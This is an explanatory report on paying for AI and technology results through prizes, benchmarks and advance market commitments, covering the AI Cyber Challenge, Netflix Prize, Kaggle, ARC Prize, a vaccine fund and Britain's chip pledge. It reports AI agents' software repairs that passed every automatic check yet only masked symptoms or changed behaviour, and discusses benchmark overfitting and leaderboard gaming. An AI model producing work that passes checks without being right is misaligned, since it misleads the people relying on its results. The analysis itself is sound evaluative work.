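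The multiplier changed the ranking of only two teams. Theori had 227.0 points before penalties and Trail of Bits had 220.0, but Theori's errors dropped it from second place to third and reduced its prize by $1.5 million. The formula gives a 9.5% penalty for Theori's overall accuracy of 44%. Theori lost only about 7% of its points because DARPA applied the multiplier to each challenge separately and Theori made most of its bad submissions on one or two challenges.

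### Repairs that passed every test and were still wrong

A repair can stop a program from crashing without fixing the underlying fault. To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues checked the repairs made by their two simple agents. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and the other was a small agent specialised in security repairs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers first ran automatic checks that the repaired program could be built, no longer crashed on the known input and still passed its functional tests. Two people then independently reviewed each repair by hand, which took two weeks of work in total.

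Claude Code's repairs passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but the reviewers rejected the repairs for 20 of those 53 (38%). The specialised agent's repairs passed for 57 flaws, and the reviewers rejected those for 26 (46%). With samples this small, the difference between the two agents may be due to chance.

The rejected repairs had several kinds of fault:

- Some treated the symptom. Where a program could get stuck in an endless loop, an agent would set a maximum number of repetitions and leave the cause of the loop in place.
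- Others were incomplete, fixing the place where the program had crashed but not other places with the same fault.
- Some changed what the program did. One repair to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures.
- A few introduced new bugs, such as memory that the program never released.

A company that installed the image repair would have a program that passed all its tests but damaged users' pictures without warning. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a funder could find out only by paying people to check the repairs, as Zhang and colleagues did.

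DARPA's own test was tougher than the automatic checks in this experiment. A repair counted only if it withstood every relevant crash-causing input that any of the seven teams had found or the organisers had prepared. A team that fixed only one route to a flaw would often fail on an input from a rival. The test made good use of competition, since each team's discoveries made it harder for the others at no extra cost to DARPA. It was much less useful against repairs that changed a program's behaviour, because a crash-causing input cannot reveal errors such as a wrong colour.

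The finalists' accuracy on repairs ranged from 23% to 100%, but this does not measure how many of their repairs a human reviewer would have accepted. The contest counted surplus repairs for the same flaw as errors, which seems to explain part of the low figures for Theori and Fuzzing Brain. It may also have passed repairs that a careful reviewer would reject. Shellphish scored 100%, but on only 11 repairs. Its system tested each repaired program for another five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting. Shellphish finished fifth.

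### How far the prize rewarded reliability

Although no rule awarded points for staying online, the contest gave teams a strong reason to build systems that kept running, because a system that stopped on the third day could not score on the fourth. As in the desert races, one score therefore reflected both performance and reliability.

DARPA also held three unscored practice rounds between April and June 2025 under the same conditions as the final, and Zhang and colleagues report that these exposed faults that would otherwise have caused failures. In 2016, practice sessions had typically lasted 30 minutes and begun without warning, and Shellphish found them too short to reveal problems that appear only after hours of operation. Even with better rehearsals, two of the top three systems in 2025 stopped early. DARPA ran the final only once, so luck probably affected the ranking, and six days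 of operation is a short test for software meant to protect a hospital.

The reward for accuracy was much weaker. The largest penalty was 16.3 points, while Team Atlanta won by 173. If DARPA had multiplied each team's total by its share of correct submissions, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits would still have come first and second, with about 359 and 197 points, but Shellphish would have been third with 129 and Theori fourth with 101. The teams would have behaved differently under that rule, and some might have been too cautious to try new methods. DARPA's lenient formula was defensible for a research contest, but it suits open-source maintainers less well because they have to read every proposed repair. At Fuzzing Brain's rate, they would read more than four repairs for each one that counted.

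The prize gave teams the least reason to avoid mistakes that neither the functional tests nor the crash-causing inputs would reveal. DARPA reserved the right to have people review submissions after the final, which may have discouraged blatant cheating. Teams would have had a stronger incentive to avoid such mistakes if DARPA had announced in advance that experts would review a random sample of each team's repairs and deduct heavily for bad ones. With 20 repairs from each team, the experts would have reviewed at most 140, not many more than the 110 that Zhang and colleagues' two reviewers checked in two weeks of work.

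### Use since the contest

According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and helped them turn the systems into products. The agencies offered a further $1.4 million in prizes to teams that got their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Paying for adoption tests whether anyone wants the system once the organisers have stopped running it, which the final could not test.

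During the final, the systems had already found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, across ten projects, according to Zhang and colleagues. The organisers arranged for the software's maintainers to be told about them.

In 2026 Channel Dive reported that tools from the contest were already "revolutionizing" the search for flaws, at far lower cost than Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about adoption. They point out that the finalists designed their systems for large clusters of rented computers and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, whereas a volunteer maintaining a small project needs a tool that runs cheaply on a single machine. The scoring did not reward teams for spending less than their budget, and Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 in six days.

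Researchers at Georgia Tech have since started OSS-CRS, a project to make the systems easier to run and combine. Maintainers would still have to set up access to language models and decide how to handle the repairs they receive. They would also have to write many repairs themselves, since the finalists fixed only 12 of the 25 real flaws they found.

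## Prizes for a benchmark score: Netflix, Kaggle and ARC

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge needed realistic software, rented computers and six days of running time. A prize for a benchmark score is far cheaper to run. The sponsor publishes some data, withholds the answers to the rest and scores entries automatically, so thousands of teams can take part. But the teams will work on whatever raises the score, which may not be what the sponsor needs.

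### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. It published about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by 480,000 customers. For another 2.8 million ratings, it gave the teams only the customer, film and date, and asked them to predict the stars.

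Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( Σ(predicted − actual)² / n )

If a system's predictions for three films miss by 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars, the average miss is 1 star, but the RMSE is √(4.5/3), or 1.22, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Cinematch's RMSE was 0.9525, so a team needed about 0.857 to win.

Netflix split the hidden ratings into two halves. It used one half, the quiz set, to score the public leaderboard and the other, the test set, only to decide the prizes. It did not tell the teams which ratings were in which set.

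In June 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10% improvement needed to win, which gave its rivals 30 days to beat it. When the 30 days ended, a team called The Ensemble led on the quiz set by 10.10% to 10.09%. On the test set both teams had an RMSE of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier. The winner's improvement was only 0.03 percentage points lower on the test set than on the quiz set, so nearly three years of feedback on quiz scores had caused little overfitting.

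Both teams had blended hundreds of models. Blending helps because different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If two models each have an RMSE of 0.895 and their errors have a correlation of 0.93, the average of their predictions has an RMSE of 0.895 × √((1 + 0.93)/2), or about 0.88. Each extra model usually improves the score less than the one before, but even a tiny gain was worth having for teams competing to reach a 10% improvement.

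Most of those gains were not worth having for Netflix. The team that won the first annual progress prize, in 2007, spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 models for an improvement of 8.43%. *Netflix Recommendations* (2012), by the company's engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, reports that Netflix put two of the 107 into service. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to predict a rating. The other was a type of neural network. Together they had an RMSE of 0.88, an improvement of about 7.5%, so the other 105 models added less than one percentage point. The two models needed more work before Netflix could use them, because it had 5 billion ratings, compared with the competition's 100 million, and customers kept adding new ones.

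Netflix never used the full blend that won in 2009. Amatriain and Basilico wrote that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix had also begun streaming films during the contest, so it could see what people watched and what they abandoned. It cared more about choosing and arranging titles than about predicting star ratings.

Yehuda Koren, who was on the winning team, and two co-authors found in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-N Recommendation Tasks* (2010) that lowering RMSE often did not produce a better short list of films. They also found that suggesting popular films could do almost as well as sophisticated methods.

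The contest also harmed customers' privacy, which the score did not measure. Netflix had removed customers' names from the data, but *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, found that knowing eight of a customer's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within two weeks would be enough to pick out 99% of the customers in the data. A customer sued, the Federal Trade Commission raised concerns, and Netflix cancelled a second contest in March 2010.

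### Hidden test sets on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that Google has owned since 2017, runs similar contests for companies and public bodies. It usually splits the hidden data in two, as Netflix did. Scores on one part appear on a public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the other part form a private leaderboard that decides the prizes. Teams usually have to choose a couple of their entries for final judging before they see any private scores.

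An extreme example shows why the private part matters. Suppose the public part has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a team submits 500 sets of random answers, each of which scores close to 50%. The team reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of all 500 sets. The vote will score about 71% on the public part but still about 50% on the private part, because the team has learned nothing about the subject.

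Honest teams can do something similar by accident if they keep changes that happened to help on the public part. To check for this, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They were somewhat surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though teams had tested repeatedly against the same public data. This is good news for funders who want to pay by score, because a reasonably large hidden test can stay reliable through a long contest.

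However, when organisers split one collection at random, a good private score shows only that a system works on more data of the same kind. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ran on Kaggle with $1 million in prizes, the best entry on the public leaderboard classified about 83% of the videos correctly. Facebook then ran the entries on a separate hidden set that included videos from the internet. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, got only 65% on that set, and the order of the leading entries changed considerably. Collecting a second set like this costs more than splitting the first one.

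A score also leaves out any harm the organisers did not record. If a deepfake detector wrongly flags genuine videos of dark-skinned people more often than those of other people, its overall accuracy may barely change. To detect the disparity, someone would have to label the videos by skin colour and report the error rates separately.

### A prize for solving unfamiliar puzzles

The ARC Prize is meant to measure how well AI copes with problems it has not seen before. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the original set of puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with red. The test taker then applies the rule to a new grid and has two attempts to get every cell right. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers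 should not help.

In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of 100 private tasks. Each entry had to run on a single graphics chip in under 12 hours with no internet access, which limited it to about $10 of computing. The limit was important because teams could otherwise raise their scores by spending more on search. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one published method could have reached 85% by trying about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars.

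Only teams that published their code could win. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but kept its code private, so first prize went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. A second leaderboard let teams spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, a thousand times as much as the prize contest allowed, but its best entry scored 53.6%, only 0.1 percentage points above the ARChitects.

The 2024 scores were less secure than those in a good Kaggle contest. Chollet and colleagues point out that four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks and reported about 10,000 scores on them, each of which could reveal a little about the answers. Many tasks were also easier than the organisers had intended. In 2020, the best entry solved only 20% of them, but 49% were solved by at least one team, with all teams using some form of brute-force search.

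For 2025 the organisers wrote harder tasks, called ARC-AGI-2, with one hidden set of 120 for the leaderboard and another for the final ranking. The winner, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, scored 24%. Outside the contest, the start-up Poetiq scored higher by wrapping Google's Gemini 3 Pro in software that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. The first three columns below come from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and the last divides the cost by the score.

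| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's winning entry | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | $57 |

A prize for the highest score alone would have favoured the third system. The limit on computing favoured the first, which is more useful to somebody who has many puzzles and can tolerate many wrong answers. A funder who needs an answer to nearly every puzzle would have found none of the three good enough.

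### Overfitting to a kind of puzzle

By the end of 2025 the organisers thought that a hidden test set no longer gave enough protection against benchmark-targeted training. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train the model on the correct ones.

As evidence, Chollet and colleagues describe a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. This shows that the model had learned from ARC material, as one would expect with puzzles that had been public since 2019, but not that Google trained it on invented puzzles. The organisers say they cannot tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. Their own contest also rewarded training on invented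 puzzles, since NVIDIA's winning entry relied heavily on them. Motif faced a similar suspicion in South Korea's competition, and nobody could confirm or rule it out from the model's answers.

The organisers responded with a different kind of test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small video games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Of the games, 25 are public and 110 are hidden. The hidden games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so practising on the public ones should help less. One prizewinner in 2026 reported that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard.

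A player's score on each level depends on how many moves it needs:

score = (moves by a typical successful human / moves by the AI)²

If the human needs 10 moves and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%, so trying everything scores almost nothing. Scores can go slightly above 100%, up to a cap, and later levels carry more weight than early ones. But the formula counts only moves in the game, not cost, so a model can think for as long as its owner will pay.

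The organisers also worried about "harnesses", the software that surrounds a model and manages its notes and tools. They hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With one harness, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The organisers concluded that such gains came from human ingenuity about particular games, and said their official leaderboard would not use a harness.

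That distinction was hard to maintain, though it hardly mattered in March 2026, when the best models scored under 1%. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 did far better if it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Neither setting is specific to the games. The organisers now publish results with and without these features. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 on the standard set-up in September, and 99.9% for $19,000 on OpenAI's own set-up.

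*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with OpenAI's set-up but 70.3% with the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Customers can use the same features, so the higher figures are the better guide for them, while the standard figures are better for comparing models on equal terms. A contract that promised payment for "80% on ARC-AGI-3" without naming the set-up would invite a dispute.

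Such rapid change is also a problem for contracts. If a funder had signed a two-year agreement in March 2026 with a final payment for reaching 50%, the target would have been a hundred times the best score at the time. By September, any OpenAI customer could have met it.

### The 2026 contest

In 2026 the organisers ran one contest on the old puzzles and another on the games. They also, in effect, moved prize money from the score to the explanation of how a team had achieved it. An early version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered $425,000 for the top score. The terms ARC Prize published later offered $75,000 for first place and $275,000 for the best written account of an entry, which judges marked on six criteria.

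The results were announced on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that four teams passed 85% and shared a $150,000 bonus. The test had only 120 tasks, so Chen's score has a margin of error of about five percentage points and is not far above the threshold. An entry that scored 86% could easily have a true accuracy below 85%.

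Nobody won the $700,000 that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered for a perfect score on the games. Tufa Labs, a start-up, came first with 72.56%. OpenAI's model had reached 100% by then, but contest entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware.

One leading entry shows what the teams spent their time on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the puzzles and 75.56% on the games, according to the public leaderboards. It uses an open model from the Qwen family with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model onto the contest's chips, the entry removes some parts of it and stores much of the rest at three bits per number. For the puzzles, several copies of the model write and test small programs in separate workspaces, and another copy checks and revises their answers. For the games, the system keeps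 files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out.

The compression and note-keeping could help anyone who wants to run a strong model on cheap hardware, but nobody needs the finished system, which solves coloured grids. Netflix, by contrast, had customers for the predictions it asked teams to make. The ARC entries are useful mainly as published methods, so the open-source condition is more valuable than the score.

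The organisers strengthened that condition with two $37,500 milestone prizes for the best entries that teams had published by the end of June and the end of September. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs won the first with a small open model that plays by writing and running code. Tufa found that hand-built tools made its system worse, and that most of its gains came from giving the model images and from using better base models.

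The contest itself may account for only part of the rise in the winning score on the puzzles, from 24% to 91% in a year, because general models also improved. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was not built for the contest, at 78.1% in October. Contestants could start from open models of that kind, whose development other people had paid for.

### Whether prizes redirect research

The best evidence that the ARC Prize changed what people worked on comes from its first year, 2024. In their report on that year, Chollet and colleagues said they were surprised by how far well-funded start-ups would "change their roadmaps to prioritize beating the benchmark". They knew of at least seven efforts by organisations with more than $1 million in funding. One was Tufa Labs, which was still competing and winning two years later. First place in the games contest paid $40,000, which is little for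 such a company, so it probably wanted the reputation more than the money.

ARC Prize also claimed, in a post at the end of 2024, that it had helped to cause a "massive vibe shift" away from simply building bigger language models. The prize may have drawn attention to the new approach, but it cannot have started it. OpenAI released o1, the model that did most to bring about the shift, only three months after the contest opened, and had been working on the idea for much longer.

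It is hard to tell from one contest whether such a change adds research or only redirects it. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, uses better data, from a century of prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered for farm machinery. The prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents at the time, and inventors switching from other work did not appear to explain the gain. Medals had a larger effect than money. The society also chose many of the prize subjects by a fixed rotation, so the result can't be explained simply by prizes being offered in fields that were already growing.

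Large modern prizes are harder to run than theory suggests. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray et al., 2012) studied a $10 million contest for highly efficient cars through observation, interviews and surveys. The organisers had to write detailed rules on matters such as efficiency, emissions and safety, whereas economic models usually assume a simple goal. Entrants could keep their patents, although the models usually treat a prize as a substitute for a patent. Managing the contest was also a substantial job, which theorists had mostly overlooked. None of the three winning cars went into mass production.

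Payment of the most famous inducement prize came to depend on whether a good result could be repeated. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison's watch was only about five seconds out after an 81-day voyage to Jamaica, well within the limit, but officials suspected luck and ordered another voyage. The watch passed again. The officials then paid half the money after Harrison explained how it worked, and withheld the rest until other people could make copies. Harrison thought this grossly unfair, and the officials did add conditions late. But a navy needs hundreds of watches, and one excellent watch does not show that anyone else can build them.

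People who propose new prizes for AI have begun to ask for evidence of that kind. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 milestones to steer AI research towards the public good. For high-stakes uses, it calls for randomised trials before wide deployment, then monitoring to check whether a system is safe and does what its makers claim. A hospital trial takes months and cannot handle thousands of entries, so a sponsor would probably still need a quick hidden test to choose a few systems to trial.

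## Advance market commitments: from vaccines to AI chips

Under an advance market commitment, the funder pays only as customers take up the product. This guards against paying for something that goes unused, as Netflix did when it paid $1 million for a blend of models that it never put into service. The idea has had one large, well-documented trial. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. In November 2025, the British government promised to buy AI chips on a similar principle.

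### How the vaccine fund paid

The World Bank held the donors' money. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, ran the scheme, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bought the vaccines. Under Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), a manufacturer promised to supply a certain number of doses every year for at least ten years. The manufacturers' combined target was 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised a tenth of that got a tenth of the fund.

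Each dose sold for $7 until the firm had used up its share of the fund. After that, the firm had to keep supplying the vaccine at its long-term price, which Gavi's *How it works* gives as no more than $3.50. Gavi and the buying countries paid the long-term price from the start, as a "co-payment", and the fund paid the rest of the $7.

GSK and Pfizer made the first commitments, each for 30 million doses a year over ten years, according to BioPharm International's *GSK and Pfizer Provide Vaccines to Third World Countries through GAVI Alliance*. Each commitment was 15% of the target, so each firm's share of the fund was $225 million, enough to subsidize about 64 million doses at $3.50 each.

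| | Doses | Price per dose | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With subsidy | 64.3 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| Without subsidy | 235.7 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| Whole contract | 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

The scheme guaranteed the price much more firmly than the quantity, so a firm could not count on the whole sum. The standard contract obliged UNICEF to buy 20% of the promised annual supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For a firm promising 30 million doses a year, that came to 13.5 million doses, worth $94.5 million. All further sales depended on whether countries asked for the vaccine.

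### Why the design matters

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* explains why a manufacturer might need such a promise. Once it has built a factory, it cannot get the money back, and buyers can push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose. A firm that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In the model, a firm without a commitment adds capacity until

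P(Q) = c + κ/β

where P(Q) is what another dose is worth to the donor, c is the cost of making it, κ is the cost of the capacity to make it, and β is the share of the gains that the firm can win by bargaining. The best capacity for both sides together is larger, at P(Q) = c + κ. If c and κ are both $1 and β is a half, the firm stops expanding when another dose is worth $3 to the donor, although any dose worth more than $2 would justify its cost.

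A simple subsidy on each dose may not encourage a firm to build more capacity. Suppose a firm with no rivals can draw $225 million from a fund at $3.50 a dose. It would collect the money in about two years if it made 30 million doses a year, or six years if it made 10 million. If the fund earns interest for the firm in the meantime, the two subsidies are worth the same today, and the firm gains nothing from the larger factory. The vaccine scheme avoided this by linking each firm's share of the fund to the supply it promised.

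When a product has not been invented yet, the funder also cannot foresee every useless product that would meet the specification. Suppose donors lock $1 billion in a fund. A useful vaccine would cost $400 million to develop and earn $200 million from ordinary sales. A useless one that fits the wording would cost nothing. The donors cannot spend the locked money on anything else, so they would rather accept the useless vaccine and split the fund with the firm than leave the money there. If they split it equally, the firm makes $500 million from the useless vaccine and only $300 million from the useful one.

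Suppose the country receiving the vaccine has to pay a few cents per dose. It will not pay even that for a useless product, so the firm earns nothing unless it develops the useful one. The economists call this co-payment a "kill switch". It works only if whoever pays it does not share in the fund. A prize has no equivalent, since the sponsor pays before any customer has to choose the product.

In the pneumococcal scheme this test was fairly mild, because Gavi helped the countries pay the $3.50. Each country still had to request the vaccine and deliver it to children, and some chose to wait for the version they preferred.

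### What the specification rewarded

To meet the specification's "minimally acceptable standard", a vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious infections in the target region, including three named types. It also had to be at least about as safe as the existing vaccine, require no more than three doses in a child's first year, and keep for two years in a refrigerator.

A vaccine that exceeded the fund's standard earned no more per dose than one that just met it. The fund paid the same for GSK's vaccine, which covered 10 types of the bacterium, as for Pfizer's, which covered 13. Qualifying early was worth far more than exceeding the standard. Kremer and colleagues report that only $262 million of the fund was left when the Serum Institute of India qualified with a third vaccine in 2019. GSK and Pfizer had already secured the other 83%.

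The committee that judged the vaccines could amend the specification but not make it stricter. This protected firms that had already invested, but it also stopped Gavi from asking for better vaccines. A Gavi scheme with newer terms adds lump sums of $10 million to $25 million to a payment per dose, and requires its priority pneumococcal vaccine to cover at least 13 types. A rule against stricter specifications would be much riskier in AI. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to almost 100% within six months, so a buyer bound by that rule might soon be paying for obsolete products.

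The contract's safety terms were more flexible. A manufacturer had to meet the World Health Organization's (WHO) requirements, including any it introduced after the contract began. A national regulator had to release each batch. The manufacturer also had to keep samples for testing, report serious side effects and pay for any recall. If a vaccine lost its licence or the WHO's approval, Gavi and the World Bank could suspend payment.

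These terms gave the firms a financial reason to keep the vaccine safe for ten years, which is much more than a typical milestone contract does. But the terms relied on existing regulators and tests. A funder could copy the clauses into an AI contract fairly easily, but it would have to find or create an organization to fill the WHO's role.

Payment per dose also encouraged one improvement that the specification did not require. Single-dose containers qualified for the full price, yet GSK and Pfizer both developed four-dose vials, which needed new formulations, clinical studies and another round of WHO approval. Gavi credits the scheme with this innovation in its summary of the final evaluation, and says the vials were key to expanding supply and reducing the cost per dose. The vials benefited both the firms and the buyers, but a fund that pays by the unit cannot be expected to produce improvements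 that help only third parties.

### Results and objections

Gavi's full evaluation report, *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), found that supply of the pneumococcal vaccine rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. They also compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance market commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, coverage caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer babies would have received it.

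That comparison is suggestive, but the two diseases differ. The evaluators also thought countries might have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine anyway, because the disease killed so many children. Kremer and colleagues say nobody knows what would have happened without the fund, but they argue the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the scheme.

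The evidence that these commitments spur invention is much weaker. An earlier review, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, found very little influence on research, because two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development. The 2021 evaluators found no sign that the fund had accelerated any product, and the Serum Institute's vaccine arrived five years later than planned. GSK and Pfizer invested about $500 million in factories, but had planned at least part of this before the scheme began. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, made much the same criticism. The scheme is therefore decent evidence that a commitment can expand the supply of a nearly finished product, but a funder who wants a new kind of AI system invented must rely mostly on theory.

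The loudest objection was to the price. In *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI*, Light (2011) called the scheme a costly "surplus contract" and blamed it for part of Gavi's $4.1 billion funding gap. Christopher Elias, president of the health charity PATH, replied in the same journal, *Human Vaccines*, that nothing could justify making children in poor countries wait for cheaper vaccines. Kremer and colleagues quantified this argument. Under their assumptions, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that the firms would refuse the lower price.

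Light was probably right that Gavi could have paid less. GSK and Pfizer both stayed in the scheme when the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of them would probably have joined for less than $3.50. In 2020 the Serum Institute agreed to charge $2, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). The subsidy did little to encourage earlier cuts, because a firm that lowered its long-term price received its share of the fund sooner but did not receive a larger share.

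Neither side was neutral. Kremer, Levin and Snyder had advised on the scheme's design. Light had sat on the working group that recommended such commitments, and was one of two of its 24 members who refused to sign its report, as the Center for Global Development notes. The argument for overpaying is still sound where delay leads to deaths. It is harder to apply to computer chips, because customers can usually keep using their old ones.

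The evaluators also criticised Gavi and UNICEF for persistently overestimating demand. Manufacturers had to rely heavily on the demand forecasts because so little of the quantity was guaranteed. They paid to store vaccine that nobody had ordered, and came to distrust the forecasts.

### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

In November 2025 Liz Kendall, Britain's science secretary, promised £100 million to make the government a "first customer" for new AI hardware. According to the news report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, her department would commit in advance to buying inference chips, which run trained AI models, if they met set performance standards. In June 2026 the government put the commitment at £150 million. Its press release, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, includes this sum in £400 million of chip purchases for a new national supercomputer.

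The release describes the intended suppliers as innovative start-ups and British firms that already design advanced chips. But the wider plan does not require the chips to come from companies based in Britain, according to Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding*. Competition from foreign companies should give the government better chips, though it may do less for British industry.

The £150 million commitment is small for this market. *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* reports that OLIX, a British chip start-up in which the government has also invested, raised more than that in a single round ($220 million). The commitment is therefore unlikely to pay for a new chip on its own, and its main value to a start-up may be in providing a well-known first customer.

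Timing will also limit what the commitment can achieve. IT Brief UK reported that officials would use the £150 million in the summer of 2026, although the supercomputer is not due until 2030. New chips take years to design. If the government wants delivery soon, only firms with a nearly finished chip can benefit, and the commitment will help them start production, much as the vaccine fund helped GSK and Pfizer. If it signs contracts early and accepts delivery close to 2030, a firm would have time to develop a new chip.

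The government modelled the promise on its purchases of Covid vaccines. The American contract with Pfizer shows how such a purchase can work. The United States agreed to pay about $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the regulator, whose scientists judged safety and effectiveness, licensed the vaccine or authorised its emergency use. Chips have no equivalent regulator, so the buyer's own standard matters more. The press release's summary of the commitment gives a budget but no figure for speed, reliability or security.

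Speed would be the easiest standard to check, such as the words a model produces per second for each pound spent. A designer can raise that figure by having the chip round numbers more coarsely, which may make the model's answers worse. A good test would therefore also compare the model's answers with those it gives on an established chip.

Reliability takes longer to establish. Suppose the £150 million buys 10,000 chips, and the government first runs 100 of them for 30 days, or 72,000 chip-hours, without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in every 24,000 chip-hours, so the full supercomputer could suffer a failure every 2.4 hours. A chip that occasionally gives a wrong result without stopping would be worse, because researchers might publish the result.

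Security is even harder. Many research groups will share the supercomputer, and a speed test would not show whether one group could read another's data. The government would have to pay specialists to attack the chips, preferably before it accepted them.

The supercomputer's operators will at least notice slow chips and frequent breakdowns. The government could withhold part of the price for a year or two, as the US Air Force did with Boeing's tanker. But the government funds the scheme, writes the standard and buys the chips, and it also wants British chip companies to succeed. NASA was in a similar position when it judged Starliner. Nobody outside the scheme can block payment. To give outsiders that power, the government could give research groups their own computing budgets, let them choose between new and established chips, and pay part of the subsidy only when they choose the new ones.

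### Purchase commitments for AI safety

Proposals to use an advance market commitment for AI safety appear to be rare. A related idea appears in *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a report for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. The report calls for Britain to take an early lead in "AI assurance technologies", such as tools for auditing AI systems and making them secure. A summary from IAPS, a research institute, lists among the obstacles to private investment that companies cannot predict regulation, do not know which tools customers will find most useful, and may develop products with little demand. A promise to buy would directly address the risk of low demand.

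Whether an advance market commitment would produce good AI safety tools depends on the buyers, and buyers of some of these tools have a reason to prefer a worse product. Vaccines suited this kind of payment because regulators could judge their quality and the vaccinated child benefited. Vaccination also protects other people, so buyers left to themselves buy too little of it, but that gives them no reason to prefer a worse vaccine.

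Suppose a new AI model has flaws that would cause $10 million of harm, of which only $500,000 would fall on its developer. A strict auditor would find flaws responsible for 90% of the harm, but would delay the release at a cost to the developer of $2 million. A lenient auditor would find flaws responsible for 30% and cause no delay. The strict audit would save the developer $450,000 in harm, less than the cost of the delay, while the lenient one would save it $150,000 at no cost. The developer will choose the lenient auditor, even though the strict one is better for society by $4 million. A fund that subsidised every audit equally would give most of its money to lenient auditors. The co-payment would not help, because the developer really does want the lenient audit it is paying for.

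The table applies the same reasoning to five products.

| Product | Likely buyer | Can the buyer judge its quality? | Who suffers if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference chip | Computing centre | Mostly, though security flaws may stay hidden | Mainly the buyer |
| Detector of cloned voices | Bank | Partly, from the frauds that get through | The bank and its customers |
| Tool that repairs software | Software company | Partly, since a bad repair can pass every test | The company and its users |
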